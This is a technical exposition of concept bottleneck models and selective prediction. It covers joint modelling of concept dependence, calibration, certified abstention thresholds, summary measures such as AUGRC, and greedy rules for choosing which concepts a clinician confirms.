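Researchers in neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logical rules, have argued about the same independence assumption. In their systems, a network often detects symbols and a fixed program maps them to a label. In *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024), van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues proved that common training objectives push networks that treat symbols as independent towards overconfidence. Faronius and Dos Martires objected in 2025 that the setting of the proof was not typical.

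Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, replied with an experiment on pairs of handwritten digits, each 0 or 1. The network was trained only on whether the two digits differed. All 20 runs solved that task, but 11 did so by reading every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. The training data could not rule out either reading, so when the digits differ, a network that reflects this ambiguity should give (0, 1) and (1, 0) a probability of 0.5 each. A network that treats the digits as independent cannot do this without also giving weight to (0, 0) and (1, 1), which lowers the probability of the correct label.

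Swapped concepts are a smaller danger here because Joren and colleagues' detectors learn from concept labels, which van Krieken and colleagues describe as the most reliable remedy. Independent probabilities still cannot express dependence between concepts. This limit matters when part of the scene is hidden, as when something blocks a self-driving car's view, but not when the image determines every concept, since a single certain combination involves no dependence.

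*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) adds that independence is a modelling choice and that several existing systems avoid it. For wing colours, developers only need to keep the colour as one concept with several values and sum over those values. A single answer then settles the whole group. This doesn't help with concepts that tend to occur together.

### Modelling the dependence

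*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna et al., 2024) replaces independent detectors with a joint distribution. For each image, the network outputs a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ for the concepts' logits, which are scores that the logistic function turns into probabilities. Σ describes how the logits vary together. To get a label probability, the model draws M sets of logits from a normal distribution with this mean and covariance, uses the resulting probabilities to draw a 0 or 1 for each concept, and averages the front-end model's outputs over the M sets. This is the same Monte Carlo average as before, except that related concepts tend to appear together in the draws.

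The main advantage comes with confirmation. If a person settles concept k, the model moves the mean logit of every other concept j by

(Σ_jk / Σ_kk) × (η_k − μ_k),

where η_k is the logit assigned to the person's answer. In Vandenhirtz and colleagues' example, a user confirms that a bird's primary colour is yellow, and the probability of a yellow crown should rise as well. Suppose the crown's mean logit is 0, the covariance ratio is 0.8 and the answer moves the primary colour's logit up by 2. The crown's mean logit rises to 1.6, which corresponds to a probability of about 83%. For two colours that exclude each other the covariance would be negative, so a "yes" to red would lower the probability of black. It would not reach zero, because every finite logit leaves some probability.

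If η_k is set with Koh and colleagues' percentile workaround, a "yes" can lower the logit of a concept that the detector was already very sure was present, which pushes the related concepts in the wrong direction. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead choose the logit that best fits the answer within a 99% confidence region around the original prediction. The front-end model still receives the confirmed concept as an exact 0 or 1.

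On the 112 bird concepts, this model identified the species correctly 69.9% of the time before any correction, compared with 67.7% for an ordinary bottleneck model with hard concepts. The average gap between the predicted concept probabilities and the observed frequencies fell from 2.4% to 1.9%. Accuracy rose faster over the first few corrections than with the other designs tested. The model used 100 draws but also worked well with 10, and sampling added at most 0.1% to the computation. An earlier design by Havasi and colleagues, which predicts each concept from the image and all previous concepts, took 15 times as long to run.

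These results support joint modelling, but not yet for selective prediction, because they measure accuracy when the model labels every case. A better-calibrated set of concept probabilities also doesn't guarantee a calibrated label probability. The bird data favour joint modelling because every image of a species carries the same concept labels, which makes the concepts more tightly linked than if annotators had described each photograph separately.

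Another limit is the size of the covariance matrix, which grows with the square of the number of concepts. The matrix has 6,328 distinct entries for 112 concepts and about 400,000 for the 892 concepts in Vandenhirtz and colleagues' largest test. They cut the number of draws to 10 in that test to save memory.

Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, add the covariance to an existing bottleneck model. They freeze the trained model and train only a small extra module. On the bird data, the only dataset they tested, this took about 12 minutes, compared with over two hours for the full joint model. Accuracy averaged over the full range of corrections rose from 95.5% to 96.8%, but the fully trained joint model was still better with only a few corrections. Developers can switch the module off to recover the original predictions, which could be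 useful if a regulator has approved the original model.

#### When the first assumption fails too

Modelling dependence between concepts does not make up for missing concepts. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) cut the number of bird concepts from 112 to 22. The ordinary model with hard concepts then reached 47.9% accuracy and the joint model 49.0%, while a network without a bottleneck reached 64.8%.

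Their own design adds residual variables, extra values with no human-readable meaning that carry information the concepts omit. The covariance matrix includes these variables, so confirming a concept also updates them. This raised accuracy to 68.2%, but part of the evidence for a label now lies in variables that nobody can check. With 500 residual variables and ordinary training, correcting the concepts barely changed accuracy, because the model could predict the label without them. Adding a training objective that penalises wrong labels after correction restored the effect of corrections.

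Marcou and colleagues also report a problem with using an answer about one concept to update the others. On AwA2, the animal dataset, the first few corrections made the concept predictions slightly worse overall before further corrections improved them. The joint model without residuals showed a similar dip on the full concept list. A correct answer can therefore make predictions for other concepts worse if the learned covariance is wrong for that image.

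### Bypassing uncertain concepts

Another option is to ignore the concepts when they are too uncertain. *Learn to explain yourself, when you can* (Lockhart, Magazzeni and Veloso, 2022) trains the concept detector to also predict the label, as a "sidecar" to the concepts. If the highest concept probability is above 0.75, a switch sends the concepts to the front-end model as usual. Otherwise, the system uses the label that the detector predicted directly from the image.

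Lockhart and colleagues designed this for training data with missing concept labels. In one task, a model decides whether a picture shows an animal or a vehicle, and the concepts are the ten kinds of object. When 75% of the concept labels were missing, the standard bottleneck model was 50.4% accurate and the sidecar model was 95.5% accurate. But the sidecar model used its concepts on only 0.5% of the test images, so it was almost entirely an ordinary image classifier, and an ordinary classifier scored 95.4%. With no labels missing, the sidecar model used its concepts on 65% of the images.

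The switch suits tasks like this one, where exactly one concept is true of each image. It would be a poor test for melanoma, because a lesion with a 0.99 probability of dots would pass even if every other concept had a probability of 0.5.

The sidecar model still returns a label when it abstains from giving reasons for it. In case A the highest concept probability is 0.7, so the switch would bypass all three concepts and return a label from the image alone. A person could not improve that label by settling a concept, because it would not depend on any of them. Corrections can affect the label only when at least one concept is already fairly certain, which is the opposite of what a system needs if it relies on people to resolve its uncertain cases.

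## Setting the abstention threshold for a target accuracy

If developers trust the model's label probabilities, they can calculate τ from the target accuracy α. Otherwise, they can choose τ by counting the model's mistakes on held-out cases, which are labelled cases not used in training.

### Calibration and the accuracy it guarantees

Write ȳ for the label probability that the model computes for a case. It is calibrated if

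Pr(y = 1 | ȳ = t) = t for every t from 0 to 1.

Among all lesions that receive a probability of 0.7, for example, 70% must be melanomas. Joren and colleagues prove in three steps that calibration guarantees a selective accuracy of at least 1−τ:

1. Suppose the model labels a lesion "melanoma". Its probability t is then above 1−τ. By calibration, a share t of the lesions with this probability are melanomas, so the label has a better than 1−τ chance of being right.
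2. Suppose the model labels a lesion "no melanoma". Then t is below τ, and a share 1−t of the lesions with this probability are not melanomas. The label again has a better than 1−τ chance of being right.
3. Selective accuracy is the average of these chances over all answered cases. Since each one is above 1−τ, so is the average.

Setting τ = 1−α therefore meets the target, but it can reduce coverage unnecessarily. Suppose the target accuracy is 95% and a calibrated model classifies 1,000 lesions, with 99% confidence on 400 of them, 92% on 200 and 70% on the other 400. At τ = 0.05, the model answers 400 cases and is right on 99% of them. At τ = 0.1, it answers 600 and gets about 396 + 184 = 580 right, or 96.7%. Both thresholds meet the target, but τ = 0.1 raises coverage from 40% to 60%.

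A calibrated model can still be uninformative. If 20% of a clinic's lesions are melanomas, a model that assigns every image a melanoma probability of 0.2 is perfectly calibrated, but at τ = 0.1 it abstains on every image.

### Platt scaling

Many models are not calibrated when training ends. Joren and colleagues suggest correcting them with a standard method such as Platt scaling, which John Platt published in 1999. It converts the probability into a logit, s = ln(ȳ / (1 − ȳ)), and replaces ȳ with

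σ(a·s + b),

where σ is the logistic function. Developers choose the two numbers a and b so that the new probabilities fit the labels of held-out cases as well as possible.

Setting a below 1 corrects overconfidence. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, a probability of 0.97 becomes 0.85, so at τ = 0.1 the model abstains instead of answering. The shift b corrects for a label that is rarer or more common than in training. Joren and colleagues balanced their skin datasets, so half of the images show the disease. If only 5% of a clinic's lesions are melanomas, the right shift is b = −2.94, which turns a probability of 0.90 into 0.32. Developers can find this shift only if the held-out cases come from the clinic.

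Platt scaling keeps cases in the same order if a is positive, so a hairy benign lesion that scored higher than a melanoma still does. It also gives cases with the same original probability the same new one. In the earlier example of a yellow breast and yellow underparts that always occur together, the propagation formula gave 0.96 when the true probability was 0.8. Scaling the two detectors would not help, because their probabilities of 0.8 were already right. Scaling the label probability would lower the 0.96, but it would do the same for other birds for which 0.96 was correct.

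A curve with only two parameters may also fit badly near the threshold of 0.95, even if it fits well in the middle, where most cases lie. A model can be calibrated over all patients but not within each group. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) is about this problem.

### Starting from a cost instead of a target

Under Chow's rule, τ equals ε, the penalty for an abstention when the penalty for a wrong label is 1. If a mislabelled form takes 20 minutes to correct and a manual check takes 2, then ε = 0.1 and the abstention band runs from 0.1 to 0.9. The accuracy and the coverage both follow from the penalties, so the developers do not choose either. The rule still needs calibrated probabilities, because it compares them directly with ε.

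The same reasoning also applies when some errors are worse than others, which a symmetric band cannot account for. If a missed melanoma is 100 times as bad as a full review and a false alarm is 10 times as bad, the model should label a lesion "no melanoma" only when the predicted probability of melanoma is below 0.01, and "melanoma" only when it is above 0.9.

If errors and abstentions both have a known price, as with the forms, it is better to set the threshold from those prices. A target accuracy is better when nobody can credibly price them, or when a hospital or regulator has already set a limit on errors. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where it is hard to put a price on a handover or a mistake.

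A target for overall accuracy can allow the model to label cases on which its confidence is well below the target. In the example of 1,000 lesions, the model could also label the 40 cases on which it is only 70% confident, and its overall accuracy would be exactly 95%. Each of those 40 labels has a 30% chance of being wrong, but the easy cases keep the average high enough. With ε = 0.1, Chow's rule would leave all 40 to a clinician.

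### Reading an accuracy–coverage curve

To draw the curve, developers sort held-out cases from most to least confident, where confidence is the larger of ȳ and 1−ȳ. After each case in this order, they plot the accuracy so far against the share of cases covered. The right-hand end of the curve shows the model's accuracy when it answers every case.

On a plot of accuracy against coverage, a model with a 95% target can use the highest coverage at which the curve is at or above 95%. In an illustration by Skirzyński and colleagues, a model covers 20% of cases at its target accuracy. When people verify uncertain concepts, the curve moves to the right and the model covers 40% at the same accuracy.

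The curve also shows how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores for the same classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. One was the network's highest class probability, and the other measured how much the output varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network. At 60% coverage, the error was 10% with the class probability and more than 20% with the other score. The difference came entirely from how the scores ranked the images.

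The left part of the curve is unreliable because it rests on few cases. After ten answers, one mistake changes accuracy by ten percentage points.

### Choosing τ when calibration is doubtful

If developers doubt the calibration, Joren and colleagues suggest treating the label probability as a score and tuning τ on held-out data. The score then only has to rank cases sensibly, so a score of 0.95 doesn't have to mean a 95% probability.

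If a developer tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the most coverage among those that meet the target on held-out cases, the choice will favour thresholds that met it by luck. Suppose a model is right on 94% of cases whatever its confidence, so no threshold can reach 95%. The 20 most confident held-out cases will all be correct 29% of the time, and the developer may then wrongly conclude that a strict threshold works. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) constructed an exact counterexample to a published rule that takes the most permissive threshold that looks acceptable on the data. In their example, the rule exceeds the error limit even on average over many calibration sets.

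A certificate is a statement that the true selective accuracy is at least α. The method that produces it can give a false statement by chance, but with probability at most δ, so δ = 0.05 corresponds to 95% confidence.

#### How many answered cases a certificate needs

The calculation is simplest for one threshold that developers fixed before looking at the held-out cases. If the true error rate is b, the chance of seeing n answered cases without a single mistake is (1−b)^n. To certify an error rate of at most b with 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%:

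- For 99% accuracy, 0.99^n falls to 5% at n = 299.
- For 95% accuracy, 0.95^n falls to 5% at n = 59.

These are numbers of answered cases, so a model with 60% coverage needs about 500 held-out cases to provide 299 answers. They also assume that the model makes no mistakes on those cases. With one mistake, the requirements rise to 473 and 93 answered cases.

A validation set of 200 cases therefore cannot certify 99% accuracy. Even if the model answered all 200 correctly, the highest accuracy that could be certified would be 98.5%. If it answered only 120, all correctly, the limit would be 97.5%. The melanoma dataset in Joren and colleagues' experiments has 616 images, so a 20% test sample would contain about 123. That sample could certify 95% accuracy, provided that the model answers enough of the cases, but not 99%.

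When the model makes e mistakes in n answers, the upper bound on its error rate is the value of b that solves

Σ_{j=0}^{e} C(n, j) · b^j · (1−b)^(n−j) = δ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n. The left side is the chance of seeing e or fewer mistakes if the true error rate is b. Statisticians know this as the Clopper–Pearson bound. In the earlier example of a clinic where the model got 570 of 600 labels right, the observed accuracy was 95%, but the bound certifies only about 93.3%. To certify 95% on 600 answers, the model can make at most 20 mistakes, which means an observed accuracy of 96.7%.

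Simpler formulas can require much larger samples. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality, under which the observed error rate on n examples differs from the true rate by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Estimating the error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence therefore takes about 18,400 examples, even if the model makes no mistakes. The usual normal approximation, by contrast, gives an error bound of zero after 200 correct answers with no mistakes. *SIFT* (2026) warns that such an approximation is valid only for large samples and gives no guarantee for a finite one.

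### Selection with guaranteed risk

Developers rarely know a good threshold in advance. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), searches for one and allows for the number of thresholds it checks. Its inputs are a trained classifier, a confidence score, m held-out cases, the permitted error rate 1−α, and δ. It works as follows:

1. Sort the m cases from the least to the most confident. The search range is the whole list.
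2. Take the case in the middle of the range and use its confidence as the threshold, so that the model answers this case and all the more confident ones.
3. Count the mistakes among the answered cases and compute the exact upper bound on the error rate, using δ/k in place of δ. Here k is log₂ m, rounded up, which is the number of thresholds the search will check.
4. If the bound is below the permitted error rate, continue in the less confident half of the range to gain coverage. Otherwise, continue in the more confident half.
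5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the search has checked k thresholds, then return the last threshold and its bound.

With 1,000 held-out cases and a target accuracy of 95%, the first check covers the 500 most confident cases. If the model made 5 mistakes on them, the upper bound on its error rate is well below 5%, and the second check covers 750 cases. If the model made 40 mistakes on those, the bound is above 5%, and the third check covers 625. The search makes ten checks, each at δ/10 = 0.005. The final confidence cutoff, 1−τ, is the confidence of the least confident case the model answers.

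The last check can fail, in which case the returned bound is above the permitted error rate. Developers should therefore compare the bound with that rate before using the threshold.

The guarantee also has a gap, because the proof treats each threshold as fixed in advance, but after the first check, the labels determine which threshold comes next. Dividing δ by k covers k fixed thresholds, but the search could stop at almost any threshold in the list. A strict correction for 1,000 possible thresholds would raise the number of error-free answers needed for 99% accuracy from 528 to 986.

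In Geifman and El-Yaniv's tests, which used a very strict δ of 0.001, the test error stayed below the bound for every target and dataset they reported. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they used about 5,000 images to choose the threshold and another 5,000 to test it. The network was 93.5% accurate when it answered everything. With a permitted error of 1%, it answered 78.6% of the test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, coverage was only 21% with a permitted error of 2%. The algorithm is still used, for example in *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which is about identifying molecules from mass spectra.

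### Newer methods of risk control

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of a threshold as a series of statistical tests. For each candidate threshold, the hypothesis is that the error rate is too high, and rejecting that hypothesis certifies the threshold. Developers can then pick any certified threshold, usually the one with the most coverage.

They can limit false certificates in several ways. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of thresholds on the list. Fixed sequence testing goes from the strictest threshold to the most permissive, tests each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. The order must not depend on the calibration data. A third option is to choose one threshold on a development set and test only that one on separate data, as *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) does.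 The table shows how many error-free answers each approach needs at 95% confidence.

| Method | To certify 99% | To certify 95% |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, chosen on separate data | 299 | 59 |
| Fixed sequence, each threshold | 299 | 59 |
| SGR with 1,000 cases | 528 | 104 |
| Bonferroni with 20 thresholds | 597 | 117 |

The result of fixed sequence testing depends on the threshold it starts from. If it starts from the strictest threshold and the model answers only 30 held-out cases there, even 30 correct answers are too few to certify 95% accuracy, and the procedure stops without certifying any threshold. Developers should start from a threshold at which they expect the model to answer enough cases.

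*Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) shows that the choice can matter, but that any method can certify little from scarce data. In 300 calibration runs with a language model, Bonferroni never certified a policy at the main error target, while two fixed orders did so in 23 and 22 runs. At an error target of 0.5%, no order certified a policy in any run.

The same study also found that its held-out cases were not independent, as is usually assumed. It had an average of 4.74 answers per problem, and errors on the same problem had a correlation of 0.45. By the standard formula for clustered data, 2.7 such answers carry about as much information as one independent answer. Several photographs of the same patient's skin could be correlated in the same way, and a developer who counts each photograph as a separate case would overstate the confidence.

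#### Guarantees that hold on average

The methods so far limit the chance that a clinic ends up with a threshold that misses the target accuracy. Conformal risk control instead gives a guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets and future cases. If half of all clinics had 97% accuracy and half had 93%, the average would meet a 95% target, but half of the clinics would miss it. The high-probability guarantee of the earlier methods is more useful to a clinic that calibrates once and then uses the threshold for years.

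Standard conformal risk control also requires a loss that only falls as the threshold becomes stricter. Selective error can rise instead, because a stricter threshold may remove a correct answer and leave a wrong one. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, deals with this by measuring stability. Let K be the largest number of places in the confidence ranking by which the chosen threshold moves when someone removes a single case from the data. With n calibration cases, the simple rule of taking the most permissive threshold that meets the target can then fall short by

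β = 2 · max(α, 1−α) · E[K] / (n+1).

With a target accuracy of 95%, 1,000 cases and an average K of 5, β is just under one percentage point. Angelopoulos subtracts β from the target accuracy. Wang and colleagues point out that selective accuracy can fall short by as much as β divided by coverage, which is just under four points at 25% coverage.

Their own method removes the shortfall by starting from a threshold that already beats the target and searching only a limited distance beyond it. Suppose the starting threshold answers half of all cases with a 2% error rate, and the error limit is 5%. With 1,000 calibration cases, their formula extends the search by at most 14 cases, which adds at most about 1.4 percentage points of coverage. The method therefore needs a good starting threshold and does little to improve on it.

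#### Certifying coverage and cost as well

An accuracy certificate does not guarantee how often the model answers. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, jointly certify the error rate on answered cases, a minimum coverage, and a utility that adds a value for each answer and subtracts a penalty for each abstention. This combines the accuracy target with the kind of abstention penalty that Chow used. Developers split their data into one part for training, one for choosing candidate thresholds, and one that they use only once, for certification. If no threshold passes, the procedure returns "infeasible".

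The benefit over an older bound varied by task. Certified coverage was 22 points higher on COCO, an image segmentation dataset, but no higher on ADE20K, another segmentation dataset.

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) adds another threshold that controls how many possible labels the model returns for an accepted case. This is more useful with many labels than with two, since returning both "melanoma" and "no melanoma" amounts to abstaining.

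These certificates apply only to the procedure that produced the held-out answers. If the model answered those cases without human help, the certificates may not hold for labels it gives after a human confirms uncertain concepts.

### Summary measures

Researchers who compare many models often reduce the whole risk–coverage curve to one number, most commonly the area under it (AURC). Risk here is the error rate on answered cases. Franc and colleagues explain AURC as the average of this error rate over evenly spaced levels of coverage. It estimates the error to expect if someone picked the coverage at random.

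Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC gives too much weight to mistakes on the most confident cases. Such a mistake raises the error rate at every level of coverage, and raises it most at low coverage, where there are few answers to divide by. In a list of 1,000 cases, a mistake on the most confident case adds about 11 times as much to AURC as a mistake on the 500th.

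Their alternative, the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve (AUGRC), divides the number of wrong answers by all cases, including those on which the model abstains. The mistake on the most confident case then counts twice as much as the one on the 500th. For ordinary right-or-wrong errors,

AUGRC = (1 − A) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½ · (1 − acc)²,

where acc is the accuracy at full coverage and A is the probability that a correctly labelled case has a higher confidence than a mislabelled one. For a model with acc = 0.9 and A = 0.8, AUGRC is 0.018 + 0.005 = 0.023. Averaged over all levels of coverage, 2.3% of cases get a wrong label that nobody catches. Improving either acc or A always improves the score, which isn't true of AURC.

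Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and on five of them the top three changed when they replaced AURC with AUGRC. On CIFAR-10, AURC rated one method better than another even though it had lower accuracy and ranked its mistakes worse. The other method scored worse because of a few of its 446 mistakes, which it made with high confidence on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled.

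Their criticism concerns averages over many thresholds. For an application with a fixed threshold, they accept selective error as the right measure, and a confident mistake should then count in full. AUGRC also averages over coverage levels that a given clinic would never use, so a model with a better AUGRC can still answer fewer cases at 95% accuracy. A clinic with that target can compare models directly by their coverage at 95% accuracy, provided each model answers enough cases for a reliable estimate.

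## Choosing which concepts to confirm with the greedy rule

If a model abstains on 100 lesions with 17 concepts each, a clinician could confirm any of 1,700 concepts but may have time for only 50. The greedy rule of Joren and colleagues ranks these concepts by gain, a measure of how much confirming each one is likely to change the label probability.

### Algorithm 1, line by line

The algorithm has three inputs:

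- the cases on which the model abstained, with the detectors' probabilities q_k for each case
- a cost γ_k for confirming each concept k
- a confirmation budget B for the whole batch.

It then builds a list of questions for each case:

1. Start with an empty list for every case.
2. Look at every concept that is not yet on its case's list, and find the one with the highest gain.
3. Add that concept to the list for its case.
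4. Subtract its cost γ_k from B.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until B is below zero or every concept of every case is on a list.

The output is the set of lists. A person answers all the questions on them, and the system then recomputes each label probability and reapplies the abstention band.

Costs can be in minutes, fees or any other unit, as long as B uses the same one. A concept that needs a specialist can cost more than one that a trained assistant can check. The cost depends only on the concept, so checking for dots costs the same on a blurred image as on a sharp one.

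Because the budget is pooled across the batch, one lesion may get five questions and another none. The algorithm can thus put human effort where the gains are highest, but it needs the whole batch before it can send out the first question.

### The gain as a variance

Before a person answers, the system can compute the label probability that would result from either answer. Let u be this probability if concept k is present, and v if it is absent. The detector assigns probability q_k to the first case and 1 − q_k to the second.

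The average of the two results, q_k·u + (1 − q_k)·v, equals the current label probability, because uncertainty propagation already averages over the presence and absence of concept k. The average change is therefore zero for every question, so it is useless as a score. Questions differ in how far apart the two results lie, and the variance measures this.

If the concept is present, the label probability moves from its average by u minus that average, which simplifies to (1 − q_k)(u − v). If the concept is absent, it moves by −q_k(u − v). The variance is the average of the squared movements:

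q_k · (1 − q_k)² · (u − v)² + (1 − q_k) · q_k² · (u − v)².

The two terms share the factor q_k(1 − q_k)(u − v)², and what remains is (1 − q_k) + q_k, which is 1. Hence

Gain = q_k(1 − q_k) · (u − v)².

Joren and colleagues print the formula a second time with a caption under each part, but they omit the square that makes it the variance.

The first factor, q_k(1 − q_k), measures the detector's uncertainty. It is largest at q_k = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and falls to 0.09 at 0.9 and about 0.01 at 0.99. Confirming a concept is less useful when q_k is near 1 because a person would probably just repeat what the detector found.

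The second factor measures how much the label depends on the concept, given the model's predictions for the other concepts. If a concept is irrelevant to the label, such as which arm the lesion is on, the gain is zero however uncertain the detector's prediction is. The gain is high only when both factors are high. Ranking by only one factor would use confirmations on irrelevant concepts if that factor were uncertainty, or on concepts already predicted with confidence if it were influence.

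The gain also equals the average reduction in the label's variance from an answer. If the label probability is ȳ, this variance is ȳ(1 − ȳ), which is high in the middle of the band and low near 0 and 1. *ReCAP* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2026) measures uncertainty about a diagnosis by its Gibbs error, which is one minus the sum of the squared label probabilities. With two labels this is 2ȳ(1 − ȳ), so the gain is half the expected drop in Gibbs error.

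With many concepts, the system has to estimate u and v by sampling, and errors in these estimates can produce a positive estimated gain when the true gain is zero. If u and v come from separate sets of 100 draws and the front-end model's output has a standard deviation of 0.26, as in case A, an irrelevant concept with q_k = 0.5 has an average estimated gain of about 0.0003 instead of zero. Using the same draws of the other concepts for u and v removes this error for irrelevant concepts and usually reduces it for the rest.

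### Selection in case A

Case A has detector probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6 and a label probability of 0.759. With τ = 0.1, the model abstains. The table shows what each answer would do.

| Concept | q_k | Label probability if present | If absent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.808 | 0.686 | 0.0036 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.838 | 0.576 | 0.0143 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.925 | 0.510 | 0.0415 |

For concept 3, the gain is 0.6 × 0.4 × (0.925 − 0.510)², or 0.0415. Concepts 1 and 3 have the same detector probability, so they share the same first factor, 0.24. Concept 3 has almost 12 times the gain of concept 1 because its weight in the front-end model is 3 instead of 1.

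The algorithm picks concept 3, the only concept here that can take the case out of the band with a single answer. If the concept is present, which has a 60% probability, the label probability rises to 0.925 and the model answers. If it is absent, the label probability falls to 0.510 and the model still abstains.

In that second branch, where concept 3 is absent, confirming the other two concepts cannot move the label probability outside the band from 0.1 to 0.9. The probability is 0.731 if both are present, 0.119 if both are absent, and between these values otherwise, so the case needs a full diagnosis.

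### How a second answer can reduce coverage

Suppose the budget also allows a question about concept 2, which has the next highest gain, and the person answers both questions before the system recomputes anything. If concepts 2 and 3 are both present, the label probability is 0.970 and the model gives a label. If concept 3 is present but concept 2 is absent, the probability is 0.821, and the model abstains on a case that it would have labelled after the first answer. The chance that the model gives a label falls from 60% after one question to 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, after two.

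| Questions in case A | Chance of a label | Average accuracy of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Concept 3 | 60% | 92.5% |
| Concepts 3 and 1 | 36% | 95.2% |
| Concepts 3 and 2 | 42% | 97.0% |
| All three | 42% | 97.0% |

The accuracies assume that the detectors and the front-end model give correct probabilities.

For a fixed τ, confirmation can't reduce coverage below its level without any confirmation, because people confirm concepts only in cases where the model abstains. But an additional confirmation can reduce coverage, although Joren and colleagues write that in principle, confirmation always improves it. On their synthetic dataset noisyconcepts25, whose labels follow the same formula as case A, coverage at τ = 0.1 was 44.7% with a 20% budget and 38.7% with a 50% budget.

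The second answer is informative because it separates the lesions that the model would have labelled at 0.925 into a larger group with a probability of 0.970 and a smaller one with 0.821. Coverage falls because the fixed band excludes the smaller group, even though the labels across both groups are right 92.5% of the time. A clinic that wants every label to be at least 90% certain, given what a person could easily check, has a reason to ask and accept the lower coverage, but one that only needs 90% accuracy on average gains nothing by asking.

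### What the printed algorithm leaves out

Joren and colleagues introduce costs so that they can influence the selection, but step 2 compares only the gains. A concept's cost therefore affects how quickly the budget runs out, but not which concept is chosen next.

Suppose that on each of 100 abstained lesions, checking the vessels takes ten minutes and has a gain of 0.04, while checking the pigmentation takes one minute and has a gain of 0.02. A clinician who follows the printed rule for an hour would check the vessels on about six lesions, for a total gain of 0.24. Ranking the checks by gain per minute would put pigmentation first, and the clinician could then check it on 60 lesions, for a total gain of 1.2.

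The algorithm can also exceed its budget, because it checks whether the remaining budget B is below zero only after adding a concept. With a budget of 50 and a cost of 1 per concept, B is zero after 50 selections, so the loop runs once more and selects a 51st concept. When costs differ, the overshoot can be as large as the cost of the last concept. This hardly matters when the budget covers thousands of quick checks, but it does matter when the budget covers only a few specialist reviews. Developers can avoid the overshoot by checking that each concept fits within the remaining budget before adding it.

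A more consequential omission is that the algorithm never updates the gains. It computes them from the detectors' original probabilities, so its loop is equivalent to sorting all the gains once and going down the list. In case A, concept 2 keeps its gain of 0.0143 after the person checks concept 3, but the gain should become 0.0047 if concept 3 is present and 0.0388 if it is absent.

The algorithm also doesn't check whether a case could already have left the band. Suppose case A shares its batch with a second case, which has the same front-end model and detector probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.98. The second case's label probability is 0.894, just inside the band, and its highest gain is 0.0067, for concept 2. If the budget allows two confirmations, both go to case A, whose gains of 0.0415 and 0.0143 are higher. The model then labels case A with a probability of 42% and never labels the second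 case.

Asking one question on each case would produce 1.2 labels on average from the same two confirmations, compared with 0.42. On the second case, concept 2 has a 60% probability of being present, and confirming its presence would raise the label probability to 0.960.

### Asking one question at a time

Skirzyński and colleagues use a sequential version for their Sudoku benchmark. For each board on which the model abstains, the procedure is as follows:

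1. Score every concept that the person has not yet verified by q_k(1 − q_k) · |u − v| / γ_k. This uses the absolute difference where Joren and colleagues use the square.
2. Ask the person about the concept with the highest score, and replace its probability with the answer.
3. Recompute the label probability.
4. Stop if the board has left the abstention band, if no remaining concept would change the label probability, or if the person has answered b questions on this board. Otherwise, return to step 1.

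Dividing by γ_k corrects the first omission, and recomputing after each answer keeps the gains up to date. The limit b applies to each board separately and replaces the pooled budget B. Because b is a whole number of questions, the rule cannot overshoot it.

In case A, this version also starts with concept 3. If the concept is present, the questions stop and the model gives the label, so a later answer cannot move the case back into the band. The chance of a label stays at 60% however large b is. With b = 3, the person answers one question if concept 3 is present and three if it is absent, an average of 1.8.

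In the second situation, the two additional questions are wasted because no combination of answers can move the case out of the band. The procedure continues because the remaining concepts still change the label probability. Developers could add a check for this, which takes only two calculations with logistic regression. One sets every remaining concept to the value that raises the label probability, and the other sets every one to the value that lowers it. If both results are inside the band, the case should go straight to full review.

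#### The order of questions on a Sudoku board

The score becomes very simple when the front-end model is the known Sudoku rule, under which the label probability is the product of all 27 concept probabilities. If a row is certain to break its rule, the product is zero, so v = 0. If the row is certain to satisfy it, u is the product of the other 26 probabilities. The score then reduces to

ȳ · (1 − q_k) / γ_k,

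where ȳ is the current label probability, which is the same for every concept on the board. With equal costs, the procedure asks about the rule that the model considers most likely to be broken.

Suppose one block satisfies its rule with probability 0.6, one row with probability 0.7, and the other 25 rules hold with probability 0.999 each. The board has a 41% probability of being valid, so at τ = 0.1 the model abstains. The person checks the block first. There is a 40% chance that it breaks the rule, in which case the label probability drops to zero and the model labels the board invalid after one question. If the block is correct, the label probability rises to 0.68 and the person checks the row. Either answer is then enough to label the board, because the label probability becomes 0 or 0.975. This takes 1.6 questions on average, while a batch list with both concepts would always take two.

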